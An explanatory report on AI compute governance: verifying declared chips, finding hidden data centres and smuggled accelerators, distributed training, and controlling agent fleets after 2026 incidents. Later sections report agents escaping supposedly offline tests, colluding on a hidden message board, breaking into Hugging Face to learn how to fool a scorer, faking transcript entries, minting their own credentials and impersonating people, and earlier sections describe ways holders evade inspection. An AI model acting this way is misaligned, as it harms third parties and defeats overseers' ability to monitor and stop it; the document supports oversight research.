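In both reports, holders first declare which chips they own and what the chips have been doing, and the centre then tries to find out whether the declaration is true and complete. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest holder can describe a job falsely, admit to a forbidden job and hope nobody notices, run a secret job on declared chips, or use chips it never declared. A sensible cheat picks whichever of these the centre checks least well. If inspectors would catch each of the first three 95% of the time but find a hidden site only 20% of the time, the scheme is about 20% effective.

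| Method | What it detects | What the holder has to reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspectors | Chips that are missing from a known site or were never listed there | How many chips it has, and where | Usable now, if inspectors can get in |
| Cloud billing records | Customers who use a great deal of compute | Who its customers are and how much they use | Usable now, one provider at a time |
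| Power sensors | Computing that the declared jobs don't explain | How busy its chips are | Meters exist, but nobody can yet convert readings into a reliable count of operations |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared jobs | Potentially code, data and model weights | Needs research and new devices |
| Re-running samples | False accounts of how a model was trained or used | Weights, code and data, inside a guarded site | Limited experiments |
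| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything the staff know about | Answers to a narrow set of questions | Usable now, reliability unclear |
| Confirmed power-off | Any use at all | Almost nothing, but it loses the use of its chips | Usable now |

A register lists each accelerator with its owner and building. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. The United States briefly had something similar under Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked. The order required cloud companies to report clusters that had a fast enough internal network and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Ansari takes the order as evidence that officials can run such a system, but notes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies had a reason to lie.

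Inspectors also have to be sure they are counting real machines. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes a case in which the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off Nvidia servers, then stuck them on dummies to fool compliance officers. An inspector who only read labels would have counted the dummies. Attestation would have exposed them if the real servers' chips supported it.

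### Power and network traffic

Sensors can measure power use from outside the chips. The centre estimates how much computing the declared jobs needed, then looks for signs of undeclared work, such as jobs that ran unusually slowly or chips that drew more power than the jobs explain. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators, or 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs account for 70 million, the remaining 2 million could be idle time and breakdowns, or almost 2,800 accelerators running undeclared work all month. At 10²¹ operations per accelerator a month, that would be enough for a training run of nearly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. These figures rule out a breach that month if the limit is 10²⁵ operations, but not if it is 10²⁴.

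Measurement error causes the same difficulty. If an accelerator and its share of the server, network and cooling draw 1.4 kW, 100,000 of them draw 140 MW. A 1% error in the meter reading is 1.4 MW, enough to power 1,000 accelerators. Baker and colleagues accept this and limit their scheme to jobs that keep thousands of advanced chips busy for months. They warn that a small operation could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and a modest agent fleet might be that small. More sensors would reduce the error, but one for every chip would mean making and installing millions. Ansari adds that no published study shows how often power monitoring would misclassify other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

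A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. It can reveal far more than a power meter, including what program is running, but the holder has to leave the data unencrypted or share the key. Capturing all the traffic between chips would also require companies to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. Nobody yet has a complete method for confirming from the captured data that a cluster ran only the declared job.

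The holder will worry that the taps and sensors are meant to spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs that both sides examine, and taking apart a random sample of the devices. The captured data would go to a "trusted cluster", a small computing site that the two sides guard together. The centre would supply and operate the machines, so it would know they have not been rigged, while the holder would control the doors and cables to ensure that only a short answer, such as pass or fail, gets out.

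Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder measure that needs no access to a holder's code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the huge volume of numbers that training passes between chips. This would prevent large training runs but wouldn't stop agent fleets, because agents mostly send and receive text.

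### Re-running a sample of the work

The centre can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. A developer saves copies of the model weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. The centre chooses a checkpoint at random, repeats the training from there to the next one on a trusted cluster, and compares its result with the developer's.

If 5% of the intervals are false and the centre repeats 50 chosen at random, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one. That chance depends on the share of false intervals and hardly at all on the total number, so using shorter intervals reduces the work. Repeating 50 intervals out of 1,000 takes 5% of the original computation, while repeating 50 out of 100,000 takes 0.05%. But random sampling is likely to miss a rare fault. If a developer joined the records of two different runs and presented them as one, only the interval at the join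 would be wrong, and a sample of 50 out of 1,000 would miss it 95% of the time. Running tests that need little computation on every interval is a better defence against such faults.

A holder might also invent a record that passes the test without doing the training. Researchers have proposed several obstacles, such as making the developer start from random weights that it can't choose and use the training data in a random order. They can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently, as models normally do. Baker and colleagues consider these strong defences, but experiments have been limited and new tricks are possible. The random order also can't be fixed in advance when a model generates its own data during training, which is common in reinforcement learning.

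Honest holders could also fail the check, because the same program can give slightly different results each time it runs. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. The centre can check a finished model in a similar way, by repeating a sample of its answers to see whether an agent fleet used the declared model. The holder would have to store its customers' requests so that inspectors could rerun them, and many customers would object.

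### Staff as witnesses

Developing a leading model has usually taken hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 in Google's paper on Gemini. Any of these people might report a violation or accidentally reveal it in an interview. A centre could encourage this with rewards, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings between employees and inspectors.

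If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. If agents do most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. The real chances are not independent, since a company would choose loyal people for secret work, but the drop would still be steep. Baker and colleagues suggest also training AI agents that work as engineers to report violations. A company could remove that training, but whoever removed it would be another human witness.

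### Switching the chips off

When none of these methods gives enough assurance, inspectors can have the chips switched off and keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten take this rule from a draft treaty of 2025. Inspectors need only a meter, seals and cameras, and they learn nothing about the holder's models. But they must check that any power the site still draws isn't running chips. If a site that normally draws 140 MW still draws 1.4 MW for what its owner calls lighting and maintenance, somebody could be running 1,000 accelerators.

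The main cost of a shutdown is lost work. Anthropic, for example, pays up to $41 million a day to rent its share of the Colossus sites. A company facing that loss would have good reason to accept power sensors and re-running instead, and Koopmanschap and Barten see the finer methods mainly as a way to make shutdown unnecessary.

### Why hidden sites are the hardest problem

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked at what facility size each method would stop working as smaller facilities came to matter. They call that size the enforcement breaking point. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules (preventing escape), getting all new chips into monitored facilities (preventing uncontrolled acquisition), and finding chips that are already elsewhere (detecting hidden capacity). Most of the proposals contain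 more on preventing escape than on the other two.

Smaller facilities matter more each year because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, a training run that required 100,000 accelerators would require only 1,000 in under seven years, even without faster chips. To keep blocking that ability, a treaty would have to lower its limit repeatedly.

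Preventing escape gets more expensive as the limit falls, because the rules then cover more facilities and owners. It doesn't get much harder in principle, because inspectors already know where the chips are and can cut the power in the worst case.

New chips are also fairly easy to follow, because so few companies can make them. Inspectors could track each accelerator from the factory to its data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused to allow this. Stealing a small shipment on the way would matter more under a low limit. Eventually a secret factory making cruder chips might be enough to supply a hidden data centre, but the factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre.

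Finding hidden chips is different, because a small facility gives off fewer signs of its presence and resembles many more innocent buildings. Four of the eight proposals set an absolute limit on the size of a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. With the same figures as before, 1.4 kW and 10²¹ operations a month per accelerator, these are the sites a violator would need:

| Limit on a training run (operations) | Accelerators needed to reach it in ten months | Power | What the site looks like from outside |
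|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 140 MW | A very large data centre |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 14 MW | A small building with far too much cooling equipment |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | An ordinary industrial building, hospital or large supermarket |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.14 MW | A 12-metre container with air conditioners |

A 140 MW site uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes, so the local power company knows about it and satellites can see it. Ten thousand accelerators fit in about 2,000 square metres, but they give off so much heat that the building will probably have cooling towers, which are rare on American commercial buildings of that size. Ordinary air-cooled chillers are enough for 1,000 accelerators, and a container of 100 uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

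Power records are less useful for finding smaller data centres. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 MW, which is few enough to visit, although smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of other businesses in the United States alone use about that much. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of a million such businesses, inspectors would have 10,000 sites to search needlessly. A site that generates its own power won't appear in the grid's records.

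Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure comes from a single test of software that identifies data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, so the figure rests on very few misses. Intelligence agencies may do better than the published research, but outsiders can't say by how much.

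The number of chips missing from the records also limits how many could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten put that number at around a million, but the records are rough. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its ownership data that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole amount that might be hidden.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should mainly track chips rather than hope to find secret buildings. If every new chip went into a monitored facility, governments would need only one large search for hidden chips, at the start. Any chips still hidden after that would wear out without being replaced.

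### What smuggling shows about tracking

Export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, and large numbers of chips have got past them. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Its evidence included 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

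Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents of AI compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The middle estimate averages more than 200,000 a year over the three years since export controls began, and the low end about 100,000. The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

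Customs records provide similar evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Differences in how the two countries classify goods might explain some of the gap. But comparing the two sets of records takes little effort, and a smuggler can't prevent it by deceiving one customs service.

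Recent prosecutions show roughly how large a single smuggling operation might be, though none of the allegations below has been proved in court. In October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, a California businessman, for allegedly sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. One order in the indictment, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million in total. At that price $300 million buys roughly 1,070 servers, or 8,500 accelerators if each server holds the usual eight. That is almost enough for one site of a size that satellites can barely detect.

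Insiders can also defeat a tracking system. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 advanced servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure".

The case with the hair dryer was much larger. Super Micro, a server maker, sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Bangkok, which allegedly passed them on to China. One of Super Micro's founders is among the accused and has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the roughly 100 MW of data-centre space that so many servers needed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans to grow in a friendly country are no reason for suspicion. A register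 could easily automate this kind of check by comparing a customer's purchases with its electricity supply.

The smuggling record is discouraging for tracking, but the controls it tested were weak. Sellers relied mostly on paperwork, nobody followed each chip to its destination, and the Chinese government did not want to stop the trade. The Chinese government may also be able to find smuggled chips that the US government cannot, so a treaty that China joined willingly might reveal many of them.

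### Training across scattered sites

Small hidden sites matter more if they can train a model together. Connections between distant sites are too slow for ordinary training, in which all the accelerators exchange results after every step, and a step may last only about a second. A family of methods called DiLoCo lets each site take many steps before it shares its updates.

For a model with 12 billion weights, sending a 16-bit change for each weight means sending 192 gigabits, which takes 96 seconds at 2 gigabits a second. If sites did this after every one-second training step, their chips would be idle about 99% of the time. If each site instead takes 24 steps between exchanges and rounds the changes to 4 bits each, it has 48 gigabits to send. That takes 24 seconds, as long as the next 24 steps, so the chips can keep working while the data is sent.

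Tests suggest that training one model across separate sites works at moderate scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that training on chips in separate places was about as fast as on chips in one place, while the ordinary method became more than 10 to 20 times slower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the experiment trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, joined by connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and that the model was as good as one trained in a single data centre.

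A model with a trillion parameters would be harder to train this way. On the same schedule, each site would have to send 4,000 gigabits per exchange. Even with steps of five seconds, it would need a connection of about 33 gigabits a second, which is unusual for a building that could be mistaken for a supermarket. The published experiments also used willing sites with good equipment, so they don't show that anyone could secretly train a leading model across a hundred small sites with different chips and unreliable connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers that possibility and the countermeasures, and finds that requiring owners to register their clusters makes evasion much harder and easier to detect.

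Running a trained model is easier to spread across sites than training one, because separate copies don't need to exchange weights. Someone with stolen or hidden weights could split an agent fleet among several small sites, and closing one would leave the others working. A central authority that wants to stop agents may already need to find sites much too small for satellites to detect.

### A government and its own companies

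These schemes were designed for states that distrust each other, and where a state that cheats may control its own airspace, police and chip factories. A government that checks companies on its own territory has an easier job in most respects. It can make registration a condition of doing business, question employees under oath, and fly a drone over any building. American inspectors usually need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, but for routine inspections a judge can grant one without evidence of a particular violation.

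The government also has records that no foreign inspector would get. A company that deducts the cost of accelerators from its taxable profit has to list them as assets. Power companies know who has asked for a large connection, and a site with its own gas turbines generally needs an emissions permit. By combining chipmakers' sales, tax records and electricity bills, officials could find a company that bought 20,000 accelerators but has only enough power for 12,000, and ask where the other 8,000 are. Congress would probably have to change the law first, because American tax officials are not allowed to share tax returns freely with other agencies.

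All this helps most with large, established companies, which have audited accounts and thousands of employees. It helps less with accelerators that a company owns through a foreign subsidiary, because the government again needs another state's consent. Some companies are also unusually capable opponents. Google designs its own accelerators and writes much of the software that runs them, so inspectors couldn't treat reports from its chips as independent evidence and would need their own sensors.

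The schemes' protections for the inspected party don't automatically apply when a government inspects a company. In a treaty each side inspects the other, so each has a reason to behave well, and either can refuse a device it doesn't trust. A company can't inspect the government in return, and officials could copy its model weights during an inspection. Trusted clusters that release only a pass or fail result would guard against this, but a government in a hurry might decide it didn't need them.

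A register of chips could itself help a faction seize power by showing it which buildings to occupy and which to cut off. Baker and colleagues recognise that verification can concentrate information and power, and recommend confining it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. At home, those parties could include a court and an inspectorate that doesn't answer to the president.

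Domestic inspectors might also never look at the government's own machines. They would have access to companies' data centres, but a military one could be secret even from most of Congress. Weapons would be even harder to cover. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political difficulty with detailed rules for mobile AI devices. An international inspectorate would have a reason to ask about military sites. A purely national one could know everything about the companies' compute and still be unaware of the compute that a president could use without asking the companies.

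## Control over agent fleets: incidents and proposals

Inspectors can find a data centre and count its chips, but even the owner may not know what the agents inside are doing. A central body that works through owners can control the agents no better than the owners' staff can. During 2026 several developers learned, often weeks late, that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems or sent them false information.

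### What it takes to stop a fleet

An operator who wants to stop a fleet, or part of one, needs:

- a count of the agents that are running, including those that other agents started
- an identity for each agent, so that staff can trace an action to it and to whoever launched it
- a record of what each agent did and which messages it exchanged, kept where the agent can't alter it
- credentials (passwords, keys and similar permissions) that staff can revoke
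- a halt that reaches every copy, whichever server it runs on

To redirect the fleet, the operator also needs a channel for new instructions that outsiders and other agents can't use.

Small gaps in a halt matter because agents can start other agents. A halt that stopped 99.9% of a fleet the size of Anthropic's, 30,000 agents, would leave 30 running. If those 30 could launch others and their number doubled every ten minutes, the fleet would be back to full size in under two hours.

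### Who can stop agents in three arrangements

When a developer runs both the model and the software around it, that one company controls all five requirements. This is the easiest arrangement for a centre, because the centre needs to give only one order.

Often a customer runs the agents instead. The insurer in the opening example might keep its agent software on a rented server and send each step to a developer's model. The developer can close the insurer's account, which stops the agents from using that model. But the developer doesn't know how many agents share the account, and it can't revoke the insurer's passwords. The insurer's software might also switch to a competitor's model. If the customer has its own copy of the model's weights, as the Pentagon does with Claude, the developer can't stop the agents at all.

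Anybody can download a model whose weights are openly released, so the developer has no account to close and can't recall or even find the copies. To control agents built on it, a central body has to go through whoever runs them, the company that owns their servers, or the websites and services they use.

| | Developer hosts the agents | Customer runs the agents on a developer's model | Open weights |
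|---|---|---|---|
| Who can count them? | The developer | The customer | Whoever runs them |
| Who has the records? | The developer | The customer and the developer, each in part | Whoever runs them, if they keep any |
| Who can revoke credentials? | The developer, and outside services for their own | The customer, and outside services for their own | Whoever runs them, and outside services for their own |
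| Who can halt them? | The developer | The customer, or the developer by closing the account | Whoever runs them, or the owner of the servers |

A customer can lose control of its agents, as happened in October 2026. Tecnoandroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs, a research company, was testing whether agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems in Epoch AI's mathematics test set, and never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords. Epoch AI's staff noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to. In three hours they received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees.

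Epoch AI noticed the agents before Trajectory Labs, which was running the tests, did. Trajectory Labs found out only by reading the agents' transcripts, and warned Epoch AI the next morning. It then moved the tests to a copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one. The company suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. The built-in safeguards of Google's service were on throughout. Epoch AI has not independently confirmed which model the agents used, and the orders never to give up make this a harsher test than most customers would run.

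### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented failure, and it happened in the easiest arrangement to control, where one developer owned the model and ran the agents.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into software by using a given weakness. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards in its commercial products, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI acknowledges in an August 2026 technical report that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some of these were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass.

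The trouble had started two months earlier, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in an internal software store on 12 May, asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and left their own. An internal team saw some of this around 26 May, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

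On 4 July the agents' activity made the store unavailable. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator rights. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built another board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board. One agent became an organiser, a role OpenAI had not assigned it. In its active periods it sent about a tenth of all work assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received tasks that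 originated with it. The agents also agreed on words such as "HOLD" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with each other's work.

On 11 July the agents found a way into Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined quickly. The attackers gained administrator access to a group of servers and copied four private code repositories. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were looking for ready-made answers.

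OpenAI did not know about the attack and so did not stop it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

### The week before OpenAI recognised its own agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it said it did not know which model had carried it out or who was operating the model, according to the software company Elcomsoft. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

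On 19 July another alarm alerted OpenAI to agents that were taking over parts of its research systems. Its staff investigated and found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved elsewhere. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords and learned that it had already cancelled two while dealing with the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier.

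Shutting the fleet down took even longer. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it found one more version still running and shut it down.

All five requirements failed to some degree. The count missed a version that was found on 29 July. Many agents shared one credential for the software store, so staff could link suspicious activity to a test but not easily to one agent. Revoking credentials on 5 July worked only temporarily, because agents later gained the means to issue themselves new ones. OpenAI also had no single command to halt a type of agent everywhere, and it is now building one.

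Most of the evidence was in the records, but no one had read enough of it in time. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the two investigations looked at different logs or counted different things. The false entries METR found were small trials, and the agents' preparations for them were visible in the same transcripts. METR could not rule out other false entries that were better hidden.

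The decision of 27 June mattered at least as much as any missing tool, because staff knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and they could have stopped the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it has the benefit of hindsight.

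METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They relied heavily on AI agents to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important without a note. They did not examine how the company responded, so the account of the missed alarms and the slow shutdown comes mostly from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent embarrassing facts but might have left some out.

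Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI says its agents gained administrator control over a cluster in its research environment, and that its staff took back control and began to rebuild the cluster within about a day. A United Nations panel defines loss of control as when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI had failed to constrain its agents for weeks, but it could stop most of them once it tried.

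A government would have done no better during most of this incident. If it had ordered OpenAI on 12 July to stop attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's managers would have sincerely denied that they were doing so.

### Other incidents of 2026

| Incident | Setting | Did agents reach a live system? | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic hacking cases, the earliest in January | Tests that were meant to be offline | Yes | July and August |
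| Access to Australian Medicare data, June | Reportedly a test | Yes, reportedly | Late September |
| UK government tests, July | Tests with deliberate internet access | Yes | 4 August |
| Hugging Face, July | Test that was meant to be offline | Yes | 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July |
| False murder tip, July | Test | Yes, but a spam filter caught it | 28 September |
| US visa forms, May and August | Tests | Yes, but officials processed none | Late September |
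| Epoch AI's website, October | Test by a customer | Yes | The same day |

Most of these incidents began as tests, but the agents reached real systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet, and that the agents treated real organisations as part of the exercise. A better way to halt the agents would have made no difference while everybody believed they were offline.

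In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access in a set of 122 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards, took a series of unauthorised actions. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that one agent invented identities to plant malicious software. Stokel-Walker adds in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that an OpenAI model also acted without permission. The institute that ran these tests is part of a government, so a central controller that runs its own fleet can have the same problem as a company.

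Anthropic held evidence of one incident for about seven months before finding it, which shows how long it can take to read the records. The company first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems, four of them at the same organisation, according to Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this review missed a separate batch. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and in August found a case from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

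In October Anthropic disclosed less serious cases. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that its agents submitted 20 incomplete applications through the State Department's public visa website. Most reports date one application to May and the other 19 to August 2026, though PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025. On 18 July another agent sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later and took another nine days to tell the police.

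TGCOM24's *Anthropic* reports that some of the October cases came from Anthropic employees' own use of agents rather than from tests. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring catches such behaviour, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. The precaution is sensible, but the company can't apply it to agents whose job is to use the internet.

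The Medicare case is less certain. Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* says that an OpenAI agent allegedly reached non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, in June. Australia was conducting a forensic investigation by late September, when YAC News covered the case in *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). An intruder could have had three months to go further while the government that owned the data did not know whom to ask about it.

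These incidents are weak evidence of how often fleets misbehave. Companies searched hardest after July, agents in ordinary use have safeguards that many of the tests left out, and nobody has published comparable figures for customers' agents. The delays are more informative because they recur at two leading developers with strong reasons to look for misbehavior.

### Identifiers, registries and shared revocation

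Hugging Face spent a week in July looking for an unknown intruder while OpenAI had the records that would have identified it on its servers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents that would close such gaps between organisations. It compares these systems to the protocols that let a browser check which website it has reached. The proposals include identifiers for agents, links between an agent and a legally responsible person or company, separate channels for agents' traffic, incident reporting, and ways to undo what an agent has done.

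In one possible design for an agent identifier, the operator gives the agent a secret key, which the agent's software uses to sign each request to a website. The website checks the signature against a public list to learn who operates the agent. If the agent misbehaves, the website can block it and tell the operator which agent it was.

A limited version is already in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, so websites can recognise them. The signature identifies OpenAI's service, but not the customer who gave the agent its task. Such a signature would not have helped Hugging Face, because the July agents weren't supposed to reach the internet and so had no need for one.

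Without a signature, outsiders have to guess whose agent they are dealing with. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that called themselves OpenAI's, but anyone can make that claim. Transluce, a research laboratory, reported that AI agents tried and failed to hack Canada's national archive in May and June. *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still reviewing at the start of October whether those agents were its own. An agent can also pretend to be a person, as the agents on Epoch AI's hotline did. Identifiers would therefore help most on services that refuse unsigned agents and can tell agents from people.

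American work on common standards is at an early stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and asked industry how existing identification and authorisation methods could apply to them. The institute's standards are normally voluntary, so an operator who wanted to hide a fleet would not adopt them, though a large company might do so to win customers' trust.

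A registry would list agents' identifiers and the companies behind them. Listing every agent might be impractical. If Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents each ran for an hour and were then replaced by new ones, the company would have to register 720,000 a day. It would be easier to register operators and require each to keep its own list, which officials could demand after an incident. Officials would then have to rely on the operator's count, and OpenAI's was wrong for six days in July.

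Of the proposals, shared revocation would give a central authority the most reach. Operators and services would check a common list and reject any agent whose identifier was on it, so a developer or an official could cut off a runaway fleet at thousands of websites at once. The web has a similar system for cancelling websites' certificates, with a mixed record. Many browsers have accepted a certificate when they couldn't reach the service that lists cancelled ones, because rejecting it would have blocked ordinary websites whenever that service failed. Operators and services would face the same choice whenever they couldn't reach the list of revoked agents. Revocation also wouldn't stop the agents from computing, or from using any system that didn't check the list.

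The list would be as attractive to a usurper as a key that switches off chips. Requiring several signatures would involve the same trade-off between safety and speed. A registry of agents, like one of chips, could also help a faction choose its targets.

Incident reporting carries less of that risk and would probably have helped most in 2026. If OpenAI had reported what its staff saw on 27 June, other companies could have checked their shared software stores, and Hugging Face would have had an obvious suspect. The Super Intelligence Force has told companies to disclose incidents promptly, but PJ Media notes that it has not specified penalties for failing to do so. Its head, Jay Clayton, says developers are responsible when their products hack a website, according to MeriTalk. That rule is easy to apply to agents a developer runs itself, but it is less clear who should answer for the Gemini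 agents, which a customer had ordered never to give up.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish, after an incident, which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded and which training caused the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic says that after its own incidents it agreed to give METR access for an initial eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information. METR had only six days at OpenAI. Both companies could have refused, whereas an investigator with legal powers, like those who examine plane crashes, would not need permission.

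### Whose instructions an agent follows

A government might try to bypass the owner and instruct the agents directly. This would usually fail under the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their models.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's fundamental rules first, then its other instructions, then those of the business that builds on the model, and then those of the user. Text that an agent finds on a web page or in a file has no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives different degrees of trust to Anthropic, businesses that deploy Claude, and users, and also treats instructions in documents as information. These rules protect agents from criminals who hide commands in web pages. They also mean that an official notice telling all agents to stop would have no authority by default.

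Neither document gives governments a rank of their own. The law limits what the models should do for their owners, but officials have no general right to command them. If a government ordered a company to halt its fleet and the company told the agents to carry on, an agent that followed these rules might never learn of the order, and would probably continue unless it recognised the work itself as illegal or seriously harmful.

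The rules are more useful against a seizure of power. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. OpenAI rules out uses such as mass surveillance. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights or bypassed Anthropic's official procedures, it should stop helping and become passive, without sabotaging anything or resisting shutdown. A fleet might therefore refuse to work for a faction that seized a data centre by force.

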